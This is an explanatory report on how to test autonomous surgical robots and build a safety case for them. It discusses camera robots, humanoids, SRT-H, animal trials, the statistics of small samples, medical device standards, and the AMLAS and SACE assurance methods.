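The most common difficulty, which came up in 20 of the 32 studies, was matching the robot to the surgeon's preferences. Surgeons differ in training, experience and technique, so the same camera view can help one and annoy another. Some robots adapt to a surgeon by learning from demonstrations, but Colan and colleagues warn that this often takes more tuning than a hospital could manage. Less experienced surgeons also benefited more in some studies, so a trial with trainees may overstate how much the robot helps experienced surgeons. A good test includes surgeons who had no part in developing the robot and reports the results for each of them, because a satisfactory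 average can hide one surgeon who constantly overrides the camera.

The second most common difficulty, reported in 14 studies, was following the course of the operation. Many robots rely on a fixed model of the procedure, which may not cover unexpected events. The Munich software had this problem with the irrigator.

### Maestro, a camera robot already in use

Maestro, a robot with two arms on a cart beside the operating table, takes over two of the assistant's jobs in a gallbladder removal. One arm holds the camera and the other holds tissue out of the way, while the surgeon stands at the patient's side and does all the cutting by hand (*Integration of a collaborative robotic platform in laparoscopic cholecystectomy*). An optional function called ScoPilot moves the camera automatically. The developers trained its software beforehand on annotated recordings of real operations, according to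 *Laparoscopic Roux-en-Y Gastric Bypass with the Maestro™ System*.

The FDA (2025) cleared this version of Maestro in a letter dated 14 March 2025, so American surgeons may now use autonomous camera movement on patients.

Published patient data are still limited. *Emerging robotic platforms in gynecologic surgery*, a systematic review, found only one Maestro study to include. Five surgeons used the robot in 45 procedures, mainly gallbladder removals, hernia repairs and stomach reductions. Setup took 6.1 minutes on average, the surgeons switched to ordinary keyhole surgery once, and they recorded no harm caused by the device. By the 3/*n* rule, 45 procedures without such harm are compatible with a true rate as high as about 7%.

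These figures describe the whole robot, so they cannot show how well the camera moves by itself. With the news of ScoPilot's clearance, the trade site Surgical Robotics Technology published a larger figure from the manufacturer, Moon Surgical, of more than 1,100 patients treated with Maestro. That figure also describes the whole robot, and those operations came before the clearance. A hospital should ask how often the camera moves unexpectedly while a surgeon is cutting, which set-up time does not measure.

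Test results for one version of the software may also not hold for the next. Moon Surgical (2026) announced in June that version 2.7 expands Maestro from a single AI function to several. The FDA has also cleared a plan for future changes to ScoPilot, and Surgical Robotics Technology reports that this lets the company release new versions more efficiently. Hospitals should keep a short set of camera tests to repeat after every update, including some with smoke, a dirty lens and two similar instruments in view.

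### Humanoid robots

The argument for humanoids is that operating rooms were designed for people, so a robot with a human shape could, in principle, open the same drawers, push the same trolleys and hold the same instruments as staff. Kernbach and colleagues accept this argument but note that wheeled robots are more stable and can already do many fixed tasks. Humanoids still lose their balance often, and one that fell in an operating room could land on the patient or the sterile table.

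Four experiments from 2026 used a commercial humanoid, the Unitree G1. In two, the robot acted autonomously, but the tests involved no patient or body. In the other two, the robot worked inside a body while a person controlled its movements.

*ActOR* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a robot on clearing up a mock operating room with nobody in it. A camera on the wall and another on the robot's head fed a shared map of the objects in the room. A large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, used the map to choose among ready-made skills such as walking, picking up and putting down. The robot found a bottle and put it in the biohazard bin in 14 of 20 trials. In five of the six failures, the software failed to detect the bottle or misidentified something else as the bottle.

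The team also measured in simulation how much it helped the robot to check its own results. The robot completed 83% of tasks when the planner could respond to a failed step, and 47% when the first failure ended the attempt. With deliberate disturbances, such as a moved object or an inaccurate first grasp, completion fell to 52% when the planner could respond and 8% when it could not. A demonstration without unexpected events would not have revealed most of this drop.

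The humanoid in *RoboAssist* worked with a surgeon in a simulated operation. Its planner tracks the surgeon's completed and possible next actions separately from the robot's own tasks. The robot can start fetching something based on a prediction, but before any step that depends on the surgeon, it has to wait for visual or spoken confirmation, for example that disinfection is complete. A wrong prediction therefore causes a wasted trip rather than an interruption.

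The robot handed over the correct single object in 14 of 15 trials and completed a series of deliveries in 6 of 7. When the surgeon changed the order of the requests partway through, it succeeded in 13 of 16 trials, while a comparison system that followed a fixed script failed all 16. These results are promising, but with so few trials, the true success rate could be from about 70% to 99% for single objects and from about 49% to 97% for a series of deliveries.

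The safety tests are more informative. A vision system detected people getting too close, and a separate system stopped the robot when it detected abnormal forces. The vision system took 4.8 seconds to respond and the force system 0.02 seconds. An arm moving at 25 centimetres a second would travel 1.2 metres before the vision system responded and half a centimetre before the force system did. But the force system reacts only once something is pushing against the robot, so it can limit a collision with the surgeon's hand but not prevent one. Even half a centimetre is too far if the robot is holding a scalpel.

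Researchers have so far kept control of the humanoid when it works inside a body. In *Humanoid Robots as First Assistants in Endoscopic Surgery*, Cho, Mangulabnan and colleagues (2026) strapped the robot to a chair and teleoperated it through a headset and hand controllers. The robot held the camera while a surgeon opened one of a cadaver's sinuses. The picture stayed steady and the surgeon finished the procedure. But the robot sometimes pressed on tissue hard enough that it could have injured a living patient, and it blocked the middle of the narrow passage that the surgeon needed for instruments. The controls gave the operator no sense of touch, so the excess pressure may have come from the interface or from inexperience rather than from the robot.

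The surgeon in that experiment wanted the robot to give a warning before it failed and then withdraw smoothly from the patient. Testers can check both by causing a fault while the camera is deep in the nose.

### The two pig operations

Liang, Thareja and colleagues (2026), in *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery*, went further and used a humanoid robot to remove the gallbladders of two live pigs. A surgeon teleoperated the robot from a console in both operations, so they show that a humanoid can hold and move keyhole instruments in a living animal, but not that it can decide what to do with them.

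People also did more of the work than the headlines implied. Human assistants held the camera and pulled back tissue for most of both operations. No clip applier fitted the robot, so the surgeons clipped the duct and artery using ordinary keyhole surgery. UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery* says two humanoids working side by side performed one whole operation. The paper, the better source for such details, mentions a second humanoid only for a brief part of the first operation.

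The surgeon controlled the robot for 56 minutes in the first operation and 32 in the second. The team had to reposition or recalibrate it eight times in the first and four in the second, partly because the pig's breathing moved the ports and the robot's base drifted. The second pig had minor bleeding and a bile leak, which the surgeons managed. The four team members who answered a survey rated the robot's readiness for clinical use at 2.5 out of 5.

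The team's own measurements do not support one surgeon's claim to the university that a teleoperated humanoid is just as precise as an established surgical robot. The humanoid's instrument tip stayed within about 1.3 millimetres of a straight line but strayed by about 10 millimetres when following a circle, whereas established robots are accurate to about 1 millimetre. In a standard exercise with pegs, surgeons took an average of 118 seconds with da Vinci, 560 with the humanoid and 878 with hand-held instruments.

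The team put gloves over the robot's arms, which would not keep them sterile enough for human surgery, and current humanoids have no parts that can go through a hospital's steam steriliser. Changing instruments is also difficult. *A Rapid Instrument Exchange System for Humanoid Robots in Minimally Invasive Surgery* (2026) still treats teleoperation as the most reliable way for a humanoid to attach an instrument precisely.

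### What a convincing test would measure

Most of these experiments measured whether the robot finished its task and how long it took. A hospital also needs to know how the robot fails, so testers have to provoke failures on purpose:

| Problem | What to record | How to provoke it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong instrument | Wrong offers per operation, with complications counted separately | Stage sudden bleeding, or ask for instruments out of the usual order |
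| Late handover | Time from request to secure grip, including the longest waits | Change the request while the robot is moving |
| Contact injury | Drops, peak force on people and tissue, and distance travelled after a stop signal | Reach across the robot's path where its cameras cannot see |
| Broken sterility | Contacts with unsterile surfaces, and how many of them the robot or team notices | Put fluorescent powder on those surfaces and look for it under ultraviolet light |
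| Miscounts | Differences between the robot's record and a separate count by two nurses | Hide an instrument, or stick two sponges together |
| Added workload | Time that each team member spends setting up, correcting and cleaning the robot | Make the robot fail halfway through and time the recovery |

Testers should stage most of these events on phantoms, because waiting for them takes too long. In the Munich recordings, surgeons needed the irrigator in the right port three times in eight operations. At that rate, collecting 100 examples would take about 270 operations. In a simulated operating room, a team could stage 100 bleeds in a few weeks and vary how fast the blood appears.

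Measuring even common events takes many trials. To show with 95% confidence that a robot drops fewer than one instrument in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 handovers without a drop. At 24 handovers per operation, that is about 125 operations. Testers should spread these over several surgeons and hospitals, because thousands of handovers to one surgeon who has learned to adjust to the robot are much weaker evidence.

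Kernbach and colleagues propose testing robots first in the laboratory, then in varied simulations, and then in a realistic operating room without a patient. Robots would next do low-risk work such as cleaning, and would move to nursing tasks near the sterile area only after meeting safety thresholds set in advance. They also recommend scoring separately whether the robot understood an instruction and whether it carried it out. This is good advice because the two kinds of failure need different fixes. For example, a better gripper won't help a robot that brings the wrong scissors because it misheard the request.

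They also suggest gathering experience in homes and elder care. That could reveal a lot about falls and collisions but almost nothing about sterility, because these places aren't kept sterile. Tests in a realistic operating room without a patient also have limits, as the shifting ports in the pig operations showed. A robot that will insert instruments or hold the camera inside the body therefore needs in vivo tests before its first patient, but one that only carries supplies does not.

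Workload is the easiest of the six measures to get wrong, because testers often ask only the surgeon. A camera robot may spare the surgeon effort while a nurse spends ten minutes draping it and repeatedly cleans the lens. Wagner and colleagues recommend that a human scrub nurse supervise the robot at first and step in at critical moments. During that period, a nurse and a robot do what the nurse used to do alone, so the test should measure whether the nurse has more attention for the wound and the surgical count or uses it to watch the robot.

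## Testing a robot that operates

A hospital considering a robot that operates needs to know how often it makes mistakes that no one can repair, and such mistakes may be too rare to appear in a few trials. Recent experiments are small, and the best-known ones completed between one and eight operations each, none on a patient.

### Why following the plan is not enough

A robot that mills bone follows a plan based on a scan, and testers can compare the finished bone with that plan. In *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy*, Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues (2026) note that most research on surgical autonomy has focused on structured work like this, including orthopaedics and aiming needles through the skin.

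Soft tissue poses a harder problem because it changes shape when the robot touches it. Kilmer and colleagues showed how much this matters with a robot that performs part of a partial nephrectomy, an operation that removes a kidney tumour and a rim of healthy tissue but leaves the rest of the kidney. One arm cuts with an electrified needle while the other lifts the tumour with a suction cup. The team cast phantoms from the scans of four patients and tested the robot on them. The phantoms were made of hydrogel, a water-based gel that conducts electricity.

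One version of the robot planned the whole removal from the scan and a single camera image. It assumed that the tumour and its rim were rigid and would move with the suction cup. It attempted four removals and completed none properly. In three it cut into the tumour, and a supervisor stopped the fourth because the needle had come too close to the suction cup. The other version took a new image after each cut. A neural network used the visible surface to estimate where the tumour now lay, and the robot planned the next cut from that estimate. This version removed all eight tumours it attempted without cutting into any.

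The gel stretched as soon as the suction came on, before the arm had moved, so the first version's calculation was wrong from the start. Its arm could follow the plan perfectly and still cut in the wrong place. Testers of a soft-tissue robot have to measure how accurately it moves and also check whether it detects that the plan no longer matches the tissue.

### STAR and the stitching of bowel

Much of the early evidence on soft tissue came from the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), which joined the cut ends of pig bowel in open surgery in 2016 and in keyhole surgery in 2022. Bowel stitching suits a robot in some ways because the stitches must be evenly spaced or the join may leak. Testers can measure both the spacing and the pressure at which the join leaks.

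STAR depended on careful preparation. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a news article about a later robot, STAR used a special endoscope that combined 3D imaging with near-infrared light to find fluorescent markers on the tissue. Software then planned the stitches, and the robot followed a sequence of states that engineers had written by hand. In the 2022 version, the operator chose among the software's plans.

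*Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a review, reports that early supervised robots of this kind matched or surpassed experts in precision and consistency. That is an achievement, but it was achieved under human supervision. The STAR team counted how often someone had to correct the needle's position, and a robot that needs such corrections is not ready to stitch alone. The markers also meant that STAR did not have to work out for itself which tissue to join.

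### How SRT-H turns words into movement

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to do without markers and a fixed plan in *SRT-H*. Their software controls a research version of the da Vinci robot and carries out the clipping and cutting stage of a gallbladder removal. The team trained it by imitation, adjusting it until its output resembled what people had done in recordings.

*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes those recordings. Two research assistants, taught by a surgical trainee, teleoperated the robot through more than 18,000 demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders. To get hundreds of demonstrations from each organ, they used clips that did not lock and closed the scissors only partway until the last repetition.

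SRT-H has two layers, which engineers call policies. A policy is software that turns what the robot's cameras and sensors register into its next action. Every three seconds, the high-level policy takes the five latest images from the endoscope and produces three things:

- the next step in words, such as placing the second clip on the left tube
- a corrective instruction, such as moving the right gripper away from the camera
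- a yes-or-no flag for whether the robot needs correcting

The low-level policy receives the next step if the flag is "no" and the correction if it is "yes". It combines that instruction with images from the endoscope and from two small cameras on the instruments, and generates about two seconds of arm movement. Then the cycle starts again.

If the clip applier reaches for one tube but its jaws go around both, the high-level policy should raise the flag and send a correction. Once the jaws are clear, it should lower the flag and return to the clipping instruction. The web page for *SRT-H* (2025) shows the robot recovering from this mistake, from a missed grasp and from overshooting a tube. The robot could learn these recoveries because the assistants deliberately started some demonstrations from bad positions and recorded how to get out of them.

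Using words lets a surgeon read what the robot is about to do and overrule it by speaking. It also makes the two layers easier to test separately. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that the high-level policy chose the right next step 97% of the time and the right flag 95% of the time, but the right correction, from 18 possible movements, only 70% of the time. A wrong correction may do no harm if the robot can choose again three seconds later, but once the scissors have closed, the robot can't undo the cut.

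### What the eight gallbladders included

The team tested SRT-H on eight pig gallbladders that were not used in its training. It finished all eight without anyone taking control or correcting it. According to ZME Science, it corrected itself about six times per operation.

Each operation had 17 steps, many of them simple. Going by Hansen and colleagues' description of the workflow, the steps were one grasp, six clips, two cuts and eight returns to a resting position. During those returns, the robot paused so that people could do part of the scrub nurse's work, loading a new clip or swapping the clip applier for scissors.

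SRT-H was about 41% slower than an expert surgeon, but it moved the instruments less and did so more smoothly. The team gave the robot instruments that did not clip or cut, so that the surgeon could work on the same tissue. The comparison therefore measures only how the two moved, not how well each would have placed clips.

The robot also started after the most dangerous decision, which is identifying the cystic duct. The training tasks refer only to a "left tube" and a "right tube", the left one usually being the duct, although OR Manager (2025), a magazine for operating room managers, lists identifying ducts and arteries among the steps that SRT-H carried out. People had already dissected the training organs until both tubes were visible, a third robot arm held the tissue almost upright, and a rack supported it from below. SRT-H had to find two exposed tubes and treat them in the right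 order, which is much easier than recognising that the tube on the left is actually the main bile duct.

The organs had no circulation either. In one extra demonstration the team added red dye, and the robot coped with the unfamiliar colour. Dye is a reasonable test of whether a change in appearance confuses the software, but it does not keep welling up and hiding the duct as blood can.

### Into living animals

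CU Medicine, the medical faculty of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, has tested its robot on several shorter tasks in a live animal. It reports that the robot autonomously pulled tissue aside, picked up gauze and clipped a blood vessel. The robot had learned these tasks in simulation, and it did not use electric current to cut.

In December 2025 the Shanghai company MicroPort MedBot went further with its Toumai robot. According to The Daily Tribune's *Chinese Robot Makes History by Completing Autonomous Surgery Without Human Intervention*, the evidence is one 30-kilogram pig and a company statement. The robot clamped and cut the pig's bile duct. Firstpost's *China's AI robot pulls off complex surgery on pig* (2026) adds that it got 88% of the steps right at the first attempt and corrected itself on the rest. Firstpost says the robot did "nearly the entire operation", but not who did the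 remainder or how many steps there were. The 88% is also hard to interpret without knowing which steps went wrong, because needing a second attempt to grasp the gallbladder is harmless, but needing one to cut the right duct means the robot has already cut something else.

Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, give a much fuller account of removing the appendix from live rabbits. They attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary keyhole instruments, so the surgeon could teach the robot without operating through it, and recorded 849 demonstrations on four rabbits. The robot then operated on four other rabbits, all on the same day.

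In each rabbit, the surgeon placed the instruments, handed over control and pressed a key to mark each new phase. In three of the four, the robot grasped the appendix, lifted it and cut it with electric current while the surgeon only pressed the keys. This took between 15 and 34 seconds. In the fourth rabbit, one arm started in an awkward posture near the limits of its joints. A safety program stopped the arm before it could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. The team observed the rabbits for a week, and all four survived with no obvious abnormality.

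Yee and colleagues attribute the fourth result to the arm's controller rather than to the policy that had learned the operation. This helps the engineers decide what to fix, but a hospital would still have to count the result as a failure because the surgeon had to do the job. The robot did at least stop in a safe state before it had touched any tissue.

The robot's reliance on the surgeon's key presses may be the more important finding. The team's software for recognising the phase of the operation from video agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time during the live operations. In earlier simulations, the robot lifted the appendix, reached the cutting site and closed its jaws on the tissue in 81% of runs when given the correct phase, but in only 25% when it used phases predicted by software trained on the demonstration videos. The three successes were therefore achieved by a robot working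 with a surgeon who kept track of the operation. Yee and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim full autonomy.

### Mistakes that nobody can see in time

SRT-H is built on the idea that robots will make small errors and should recover from them. Kilmer and colleagues rejected that approach for tumours, where neither the robot nor the surgeon may see an error in time to correct it. A cut into a tumour is often discovered only when a pathologist examines the specimen hours or days later, and by then cancer cells may have spread.

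One kidney robot shows each planned cut to a supervisor, who has to approve it before the arm moves. The robot cuts at two millimetres a second and the planned rim of healthy tissue is six millimetres thick, so the supervisor has about three seconds to stop a stray cut before it crosses the rim.

Over the eight operations, the supervisor asked for a new plan 20 times, usually because the robot's picture of the kidney did not match what the supervisor could see. Eight of those requests came in a single operation. People also had to reattach the suction cup three times. Only two of the eight operations needed neither a new plan nor manual help. Some of the rejected plans may have been harmless, so the robot would not necessarily have failed in the other six. But the robot and its supervisor achieved the "eight out of eight" result together, and nobody knows how the robot would have done alone.

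A urologist removed tumours from four of the same phantoms, also without cutting into any. The surgeon took 3 minutes 46 seconds on average and the robot about 12 minutes. At its thinnest point, the robot's rim averaged 2.2 millimetres and the surgeon's 0.6. The thicker rim looks safer, but the robot also removed more than twice as much kidney tissue. Kilmer and colleagues do not claim that either did better, because the surgeon used different tools and had no six-millimetre target. The time difference would matter more in a patient than in hydrogel, which does not bleed, because a patient's kidney goes without blood while the surgeon clamps its supply.

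### What a few successes can prove

If a robot fails in a proportion *p* of operations, and each operation is independent of the others, its chance of completing *n* in a row without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with *n* clean operations, at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For eight operations this is 31%. In other words, a robot that failed almost a third of the time would still get through eight operations without a failure once in every 20 attempts. (The 3/*n* shortcut gives 38% here, because it is accurate only for larger numbers.)

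| Experiment | Tested on | Completed | What people did | Success rates compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRT-H | Pig gallbladders, ex vivo | 8 of 8 | Loaded clips and changed tools | 69% or more |
| Kilmer and colleagues | Hydrogel kidneys (phantoms) | 8 of 8 | Approved every cut, asked for 20 new plans, reattached the suction cup 3 times | 69% or more |
| MedBot's Toumai | Live pig | 1 of 1 | Unclear from the news reports | 5% or more |
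| Yee and colleagues | Live rabbits | 3 of 4 | Placed the instruments, marked each phase, finished one operation by hand | 19% to 99% |

Small samples like these can reveal large differences, such as the one between the two versions of the kidney robot. If planning after each cut had made no difference, the chance that all four failures would fall in one group and all eight successes in the other would be 1 in 495. The experiment is good evidence that replanning helps, but it gives almost no information about how often the better version would cut into a tumour over hundreds of operations.

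It is hard to test whether a robot meets the standard set by surgeons. Kilmer and colleagues cite a figure of 5.5% for how often cancer reaches the edge of the removed tissue in partial nephrectomies. A robot with exactly that rate would have a 64% chance of eight clean operations, so eight clean operations cannot show whether a robot is about as good as an average surgeon or much better or worse. Showing that the robot's rate is below 5.5% would take 53 operations without a failure.

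A robot that removes gallbladders would have to be tested in many operations, because major bile duct injury is rare. Commonly quoted rates are around 3 in 1,000 keyhole operations. About 300 operations without such an injury would show that the robot's rate is below 1%, and about 1,000 would show that it is below 0.3%. But a robot exactly as safe as surgeons would have only a 5% chance of completing 1,000 operations without an injury. For an 80% chance, its true rate would have to be about 1 in 4,500. A fairer trial would allow a few injuries, but it would need several thousand operations.

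### Why the true uncertainty is larger

Counting steps instead of operations enlarges the sample but adds no information. SRT-H completed all 136 steps in its 8 operations (17 each) without a failure, which puts the upper limit on the risk of failure at 2.2% per step. But a patient needs all 17 steps to go well, and a 2.2% risk at each step amounts to a 31% risk for the whole operation, the same limit that counting operations gives.

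Steps within an operation are not independent either. Kilmer and colleagues could have presented their result as 77 successful cuts, but they explain that each cut changes the shape of the tissue for the next one. Their eight operations may also provide less information than eight independent ones would, because they used two copies of each patient's kidney. If both copies always gave the same result, the sample would amount to four kidneys, and the limit would rise from 31% to 53%.

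Shared conditions cause the same problem. Yee and colleagues ran all four of their live tests on one day, with one set of equipment. If the lighting or the endoscope happened to suit the software that day, it would have performed better in all four tests. They blame the poor performance of their phase recognition software on the switch to a different endoscope. Operating robots therefore need testing at several hospitals, just as robotic scrub nurses do.

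The choice of cases can matter even more. Hansen and colleagues left out about 10% of the organs they obtained for training because the anatomy was abnormal, for example with an artery that branched or crossed the duct. This was reasonable for a first attempt, but it left SRT-H with no such organs to learn from. A robot that never failed on normal anatomy and always failed on the abnormal tenth would have an overall failure rate of 10%, yet eight organs picked at random would all be normal 43% of the time. If the testers excluded abnormal organs, they would never discover the problem, however many operations they ran.

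In *SurgVIL*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a better test for a robot that cuts the duct or artery. They tried the robot on a phantom, on normal pig gallbladders and on a separate group of abnormal ones, in which the duct and artery had swapped sides or were not fully dissected. They also found that policies trained only on phantoms performed worse on real tissue than those also trained on surgical videos. A good score on hydrogel kidneys may therefore not carry over to real ones.

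A robot's rate of bile duct injury can be meaningfully compared with surgeons' only if the robot is tested on similar cases. The surgeons' rate of 3 in 1,000 comes from patients, some with inflamed or scarred gallbladders, and includes operations in which the surgeon mistook one duct for another while dissecting. A thousand runs without an injury on organs that people had already dissected would not show that a robot could match that rate, because the robot would not have had to tell the ducts apart while dissecting, which is where the mistake that causes the injury is made.

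### Learning without waiting for injuries

Nobody can run thousands of operations on animals, and it would be wrong to let an unproven robot injure patients to measure how often it does so. As with sponge counts, testers can learn faster from mistakes that someone catches. The supervisor rejected 20 of the kidney robot's roughly 97 plans, or about one in five, and the robot carried out the other 77. Eight operations are enough to show that this rejection rate is far too high for the robot to work unsupervised, and to check whether the next version does better. It would also be useful to know how many of SRT-H's six self-corrections per operation fixed harmless misses and how many stopped the robot just before it clipped the wrong structure.

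Such substitutes have to track real danger, and Yee and colleagues found that one popular measure did not. Developers often judge a policy by how closely its predicted movements match recordings outside its training data. Among five related designs, however, the better the match, the more often an instrument strained dangerously against its port in simulation, from 6% of runs for the design with the worst match to 69% for the one with the best. The team instead compared 31 designs by letting each one act in the simulator and observing the results.

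Testing the decision separately from the movement also helps. Software that identifies the cystic duct could mark it on recordings of thousands of real operations, and surgeons could check the marks without risk to patients. The recordings should include many inflamed gallbladders and unusual ducts. Recordings cannot show how the software would respond after the robot's own movements changed the view, so the robot would still need ex vivo tests of its clipping and in vivo tests that include staged bleeding.

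Kilmer and colleagues plan to test their robot next on live pigs bred to develop tumours, and Firstpost describes MedBot's system as far from use in patients. If a gallbladder robot is eventually tried on patients, a surgeon should still approve every clip and cut in the first operations, and the testers should record each plan the surgeon rejects. They should also follow the patients for weeks to catch injuries that show up late.

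## Building the safety case

Before a surgeon tries a gallbladder robot on a patient, the manufacturer must explain why tests on phantoms, pig organs and recordings justify doing so. A safety case is that explanation in writing. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) uses the common definition, a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated environment.

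In a safety case, the claim is what the manufacturer wants others to accept, such as "this robot clips the cystic duct safely". The evidence is the test results, analyses and records, and the argument is the reasoning for why that evidence supports the claim. The conditions of use limit the claim, for example to planned operations on adults with one model of endoscope.

Test results alone leave out most of the safety case. To extend SRT-H's results on eight pig gallbladders to patients, for example, someone would have to show that the software works despite bleeding, that surgeons will expose the tubes as clearly as the research team did, and that the robot can stop safely when the tubes are not clearly exposed. More trials on the same kind of organ would reduce the statistical uncertainty but would not show any of these things.

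The FDA has already asked makers of infusion pumps, which deliver fluids and drugs into a patient's body, to submit safety cases, according to *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018). In aviation, *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) quotes a NASA report that recommends safety cases for increasingly autonomous systems, but adds that the European regulator's guidance on machine learning did not explicitly mention them.

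### From conditions of use to remaining risk

The manufacturer first has to define the operating conditions in enough detail to capture differences that could affect the robot. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an office robot whose designers list "doors" among the things it will encounter. That is too coarse if some doors are transparent, because a laser scanner may not detect them. "Gallbladders" is too coarse for a surgical robot, since inflammation, scars and unusual ducts all change what it encounters. But ten such features, each present or absent, give 1,024 combinations, more than testers could cover.

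Surgeons also discover some conditions only during the operation, such as an unusual duct found while dissecting. A safety case limited to normal anatomy therefore has to explain who would notice an abnormality and what the robot would do next.

Developers then look for hazards. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes this process for MammoBot, a two-armed prototype that supports people with weak upper bodies during breast X-rays, when staff can't hold them because of the radiation. In SHARD, one of the methods used, analysts take each robot action and ask what would happen if the robot omitted it, did it unprompted, did it too early or too late, or got a value such as the force wrong. For a clip applier, this would cover a clip that never closes, or that closes without a command, before its jaws surround the duct, after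 the tissue has slipped, or in the wrong place. Many of MammoBot's hazards came from bad timing, premature actions and misreadings of the system's state, with no broken part involved.

A hazard analysis can miss hazards the analysts don't imagine. *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025) describes a dressing robot whose hazard analysis relied on simplified scenarios, so the developers watched people dress one another and revised the robot's requirements.

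Requirements have to be precise enough to test. Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, took 146 plain-English requirements for a dressing robot and rewrote them in a structured language that software can analyse. They ended up with 117, because some requirements duplicated others and some had to be split. They also replaced vague words with numbers. "Timely" became 30 seconds in one requirement, and "a high level of accuracy" in detecting collisions became a probability of at least 0.9. The team chose these figures with an expert who had run dressing experiments in the laboratory. The collision requirement can now be tested, but a robot that just met it could still miss one potential collision in ten. Whether the requirement is strict enough depends on how hard the arm could hit someone.

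Each requirement then needs its own evidence. At a 2024 workshop in Manchester, representatives of six British regulatory and assurance bodies, from fields such as nuclear power, rail and aviation, discussed what evidence they would want. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports that this included simulations as well as physical tests, results for failures as well as normal operation, and proof that operators could intervene. The representatives also wanted developers to state their assumptions about the robot and its surroundings. None of the six bodies licenses medical devices, but the same list would suit robots in an operating room.

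The safety case must also show that stopping the robot leaves the patient safe. A patient or radiographer can halt MammoBot by saying "stop", and a separate emergency stop disables its motors. But a patient with a weak upper body may still need holding after the robot has stopped. At the end of a session, the arms go soft but stay in place for the few seconds until staff take over. The safety case has to explain what happens between an emergency stop and staff taking over.

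Finally, the manufacturer records the remaining risks, how likely and severe they are, and who has accepted them. No engineering method can determine how much risk is acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues leave the definition of "sufficiently safe" to others because it depends on ethics, law and how people weigh new risks against benefits.

### What the technical standards cover

ISO 14971 (third edition, 2019) is the general standard for managing the risks of medical devices. It requires manufacturers to estimate the likelihood and severity of each harm, reduce risks that are too high, evaluate the remaining risk, and keep updating the analysis after the device goes on sale. Safer design takes priority over protective devices, which take priority over warnings. For example, having a robot put a scalpel in a tray rather than in the surgeon's hand is a design change, while a label reminding surgeons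 to grip firmly is a warning. The standard does not specify an acceptable level of risk. It is also hard to apply to learned software because nobody can reliably estimate how often the software will fail on anatomy it has not encountered.

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard on robotic surgical equipment, IEC 80601-2-77, covers electric shock, moving parts, heat, the accuracy of controls and how a robot must be able to stop. The current version is edition 1.1, from November 2023. According to the IEC (2019) catalogue entry, the IEC does not plan to change it before 2028, although a second edition is in development. The introduction to IEC (2023) records a consensus among the drafters that the equipment only assists the surgeon, who keeps some control or supervision. A manufacturer can therefore use the standard to show that an arm stops properly, but not that the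 software has chosen the right duct.

A separate document, IEC TR 60601-4-1 (2017), covers autonomy. It is a technical report, so it offers guidance rather than requirements. It defines a medical robot as medical electrical equipment with a degree of autonomy, so some machines covered by the surgical standard do not count as robots. A manufacturer can use the report to describe which functions run without a person and what risks follow from that.

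ISO 13482 covers robots that help people in daily life. According to BSI, the British standards body, the 2014 edition was the first to set safety requirements for personal care robots. By mid-2026 ISO had a final draft of a second edition, which extends to service robots in homes and businesses and includes rules for physical contact. The draft excludes medical uses. It might cover a robot that helps someone dress at home, but probably not MammoBot, which works in a clinic. MammoBot's developers drew on standards for industrial robots that work beside people. A robotic scrub nurse is also hard to classify under the standard, because it works in surgery without operating on anyone.

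Regulators decide how much legal weight these documents carry. For learned systems, the documents leave a technical gap. Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023) point out in *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* that conventional processes assume engineers can write complete, fixed requirements before the system starts work. Nobody can write requirements that cover every gallbladder a surgical robot might operate on.

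### AMLAS and SACE

The University of York has published two free methods that address part of this gap. AMLAS is for components trained on data, such as the software that recognises the cystic duct. SACE is for the whole autonomous system in its setting, which here would include the arm, the surgeon and the operating room.

AMLAS has six stages. Developers decide what the component must do for the system to be safe, translate that into measurable requirements, collect suitable data, train the model, test it on data kept apart from training, and test it again inside the complete system. In the first stage they may count on other safeguards, such as a clinician who checks the output, but they must then allow for automation bias.

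A good score on a model's usual performance measures may be weak evidence that it is safe. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of software reading a 40 mph road sign. Reading it as 70 is more dangerous than reading it as 30, but each counts as one error. In surgery, software that mistakes the cystic duct for fat delays the operation, but mistaking the main bile duct for the cystic duct may cause an injury.

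The quality of the labels also matters. Hawkins and colleagues cite an eye-disease study in which three specialists labelled images. The same model made 30% fewer errors when the specialists settled disagreements by discussion rather than by majority vote. Surgeons can also disagree about whether a duct is clearly visible, so a manufacturer should report how it resolved such disagreements.

AMLAS mainly suits software that developers train once on labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to software that learns by trial and error, and uses a self-driving vehicle as its example.

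SACE has eight stages, and version 1.1, from July 2026, mainly revises the verification stage. The top-level argument in SACE is that the system is safe within its defined operating conditions and remains safe when it ends up outside them. Analysts describe each hazard as a combination of a situation, a state of the surroundings and a decision. An entry for a gallbladder robot might read, "while the robot is clipping, smoke hides the duct, and the robot continues". This format suits decisions delegated to the robot well, because the same decision to continue would be harmless if the duct were in clear view. SACE covers work before the system enters use, so a hospital needs other methods to monitor the robot afterwards.

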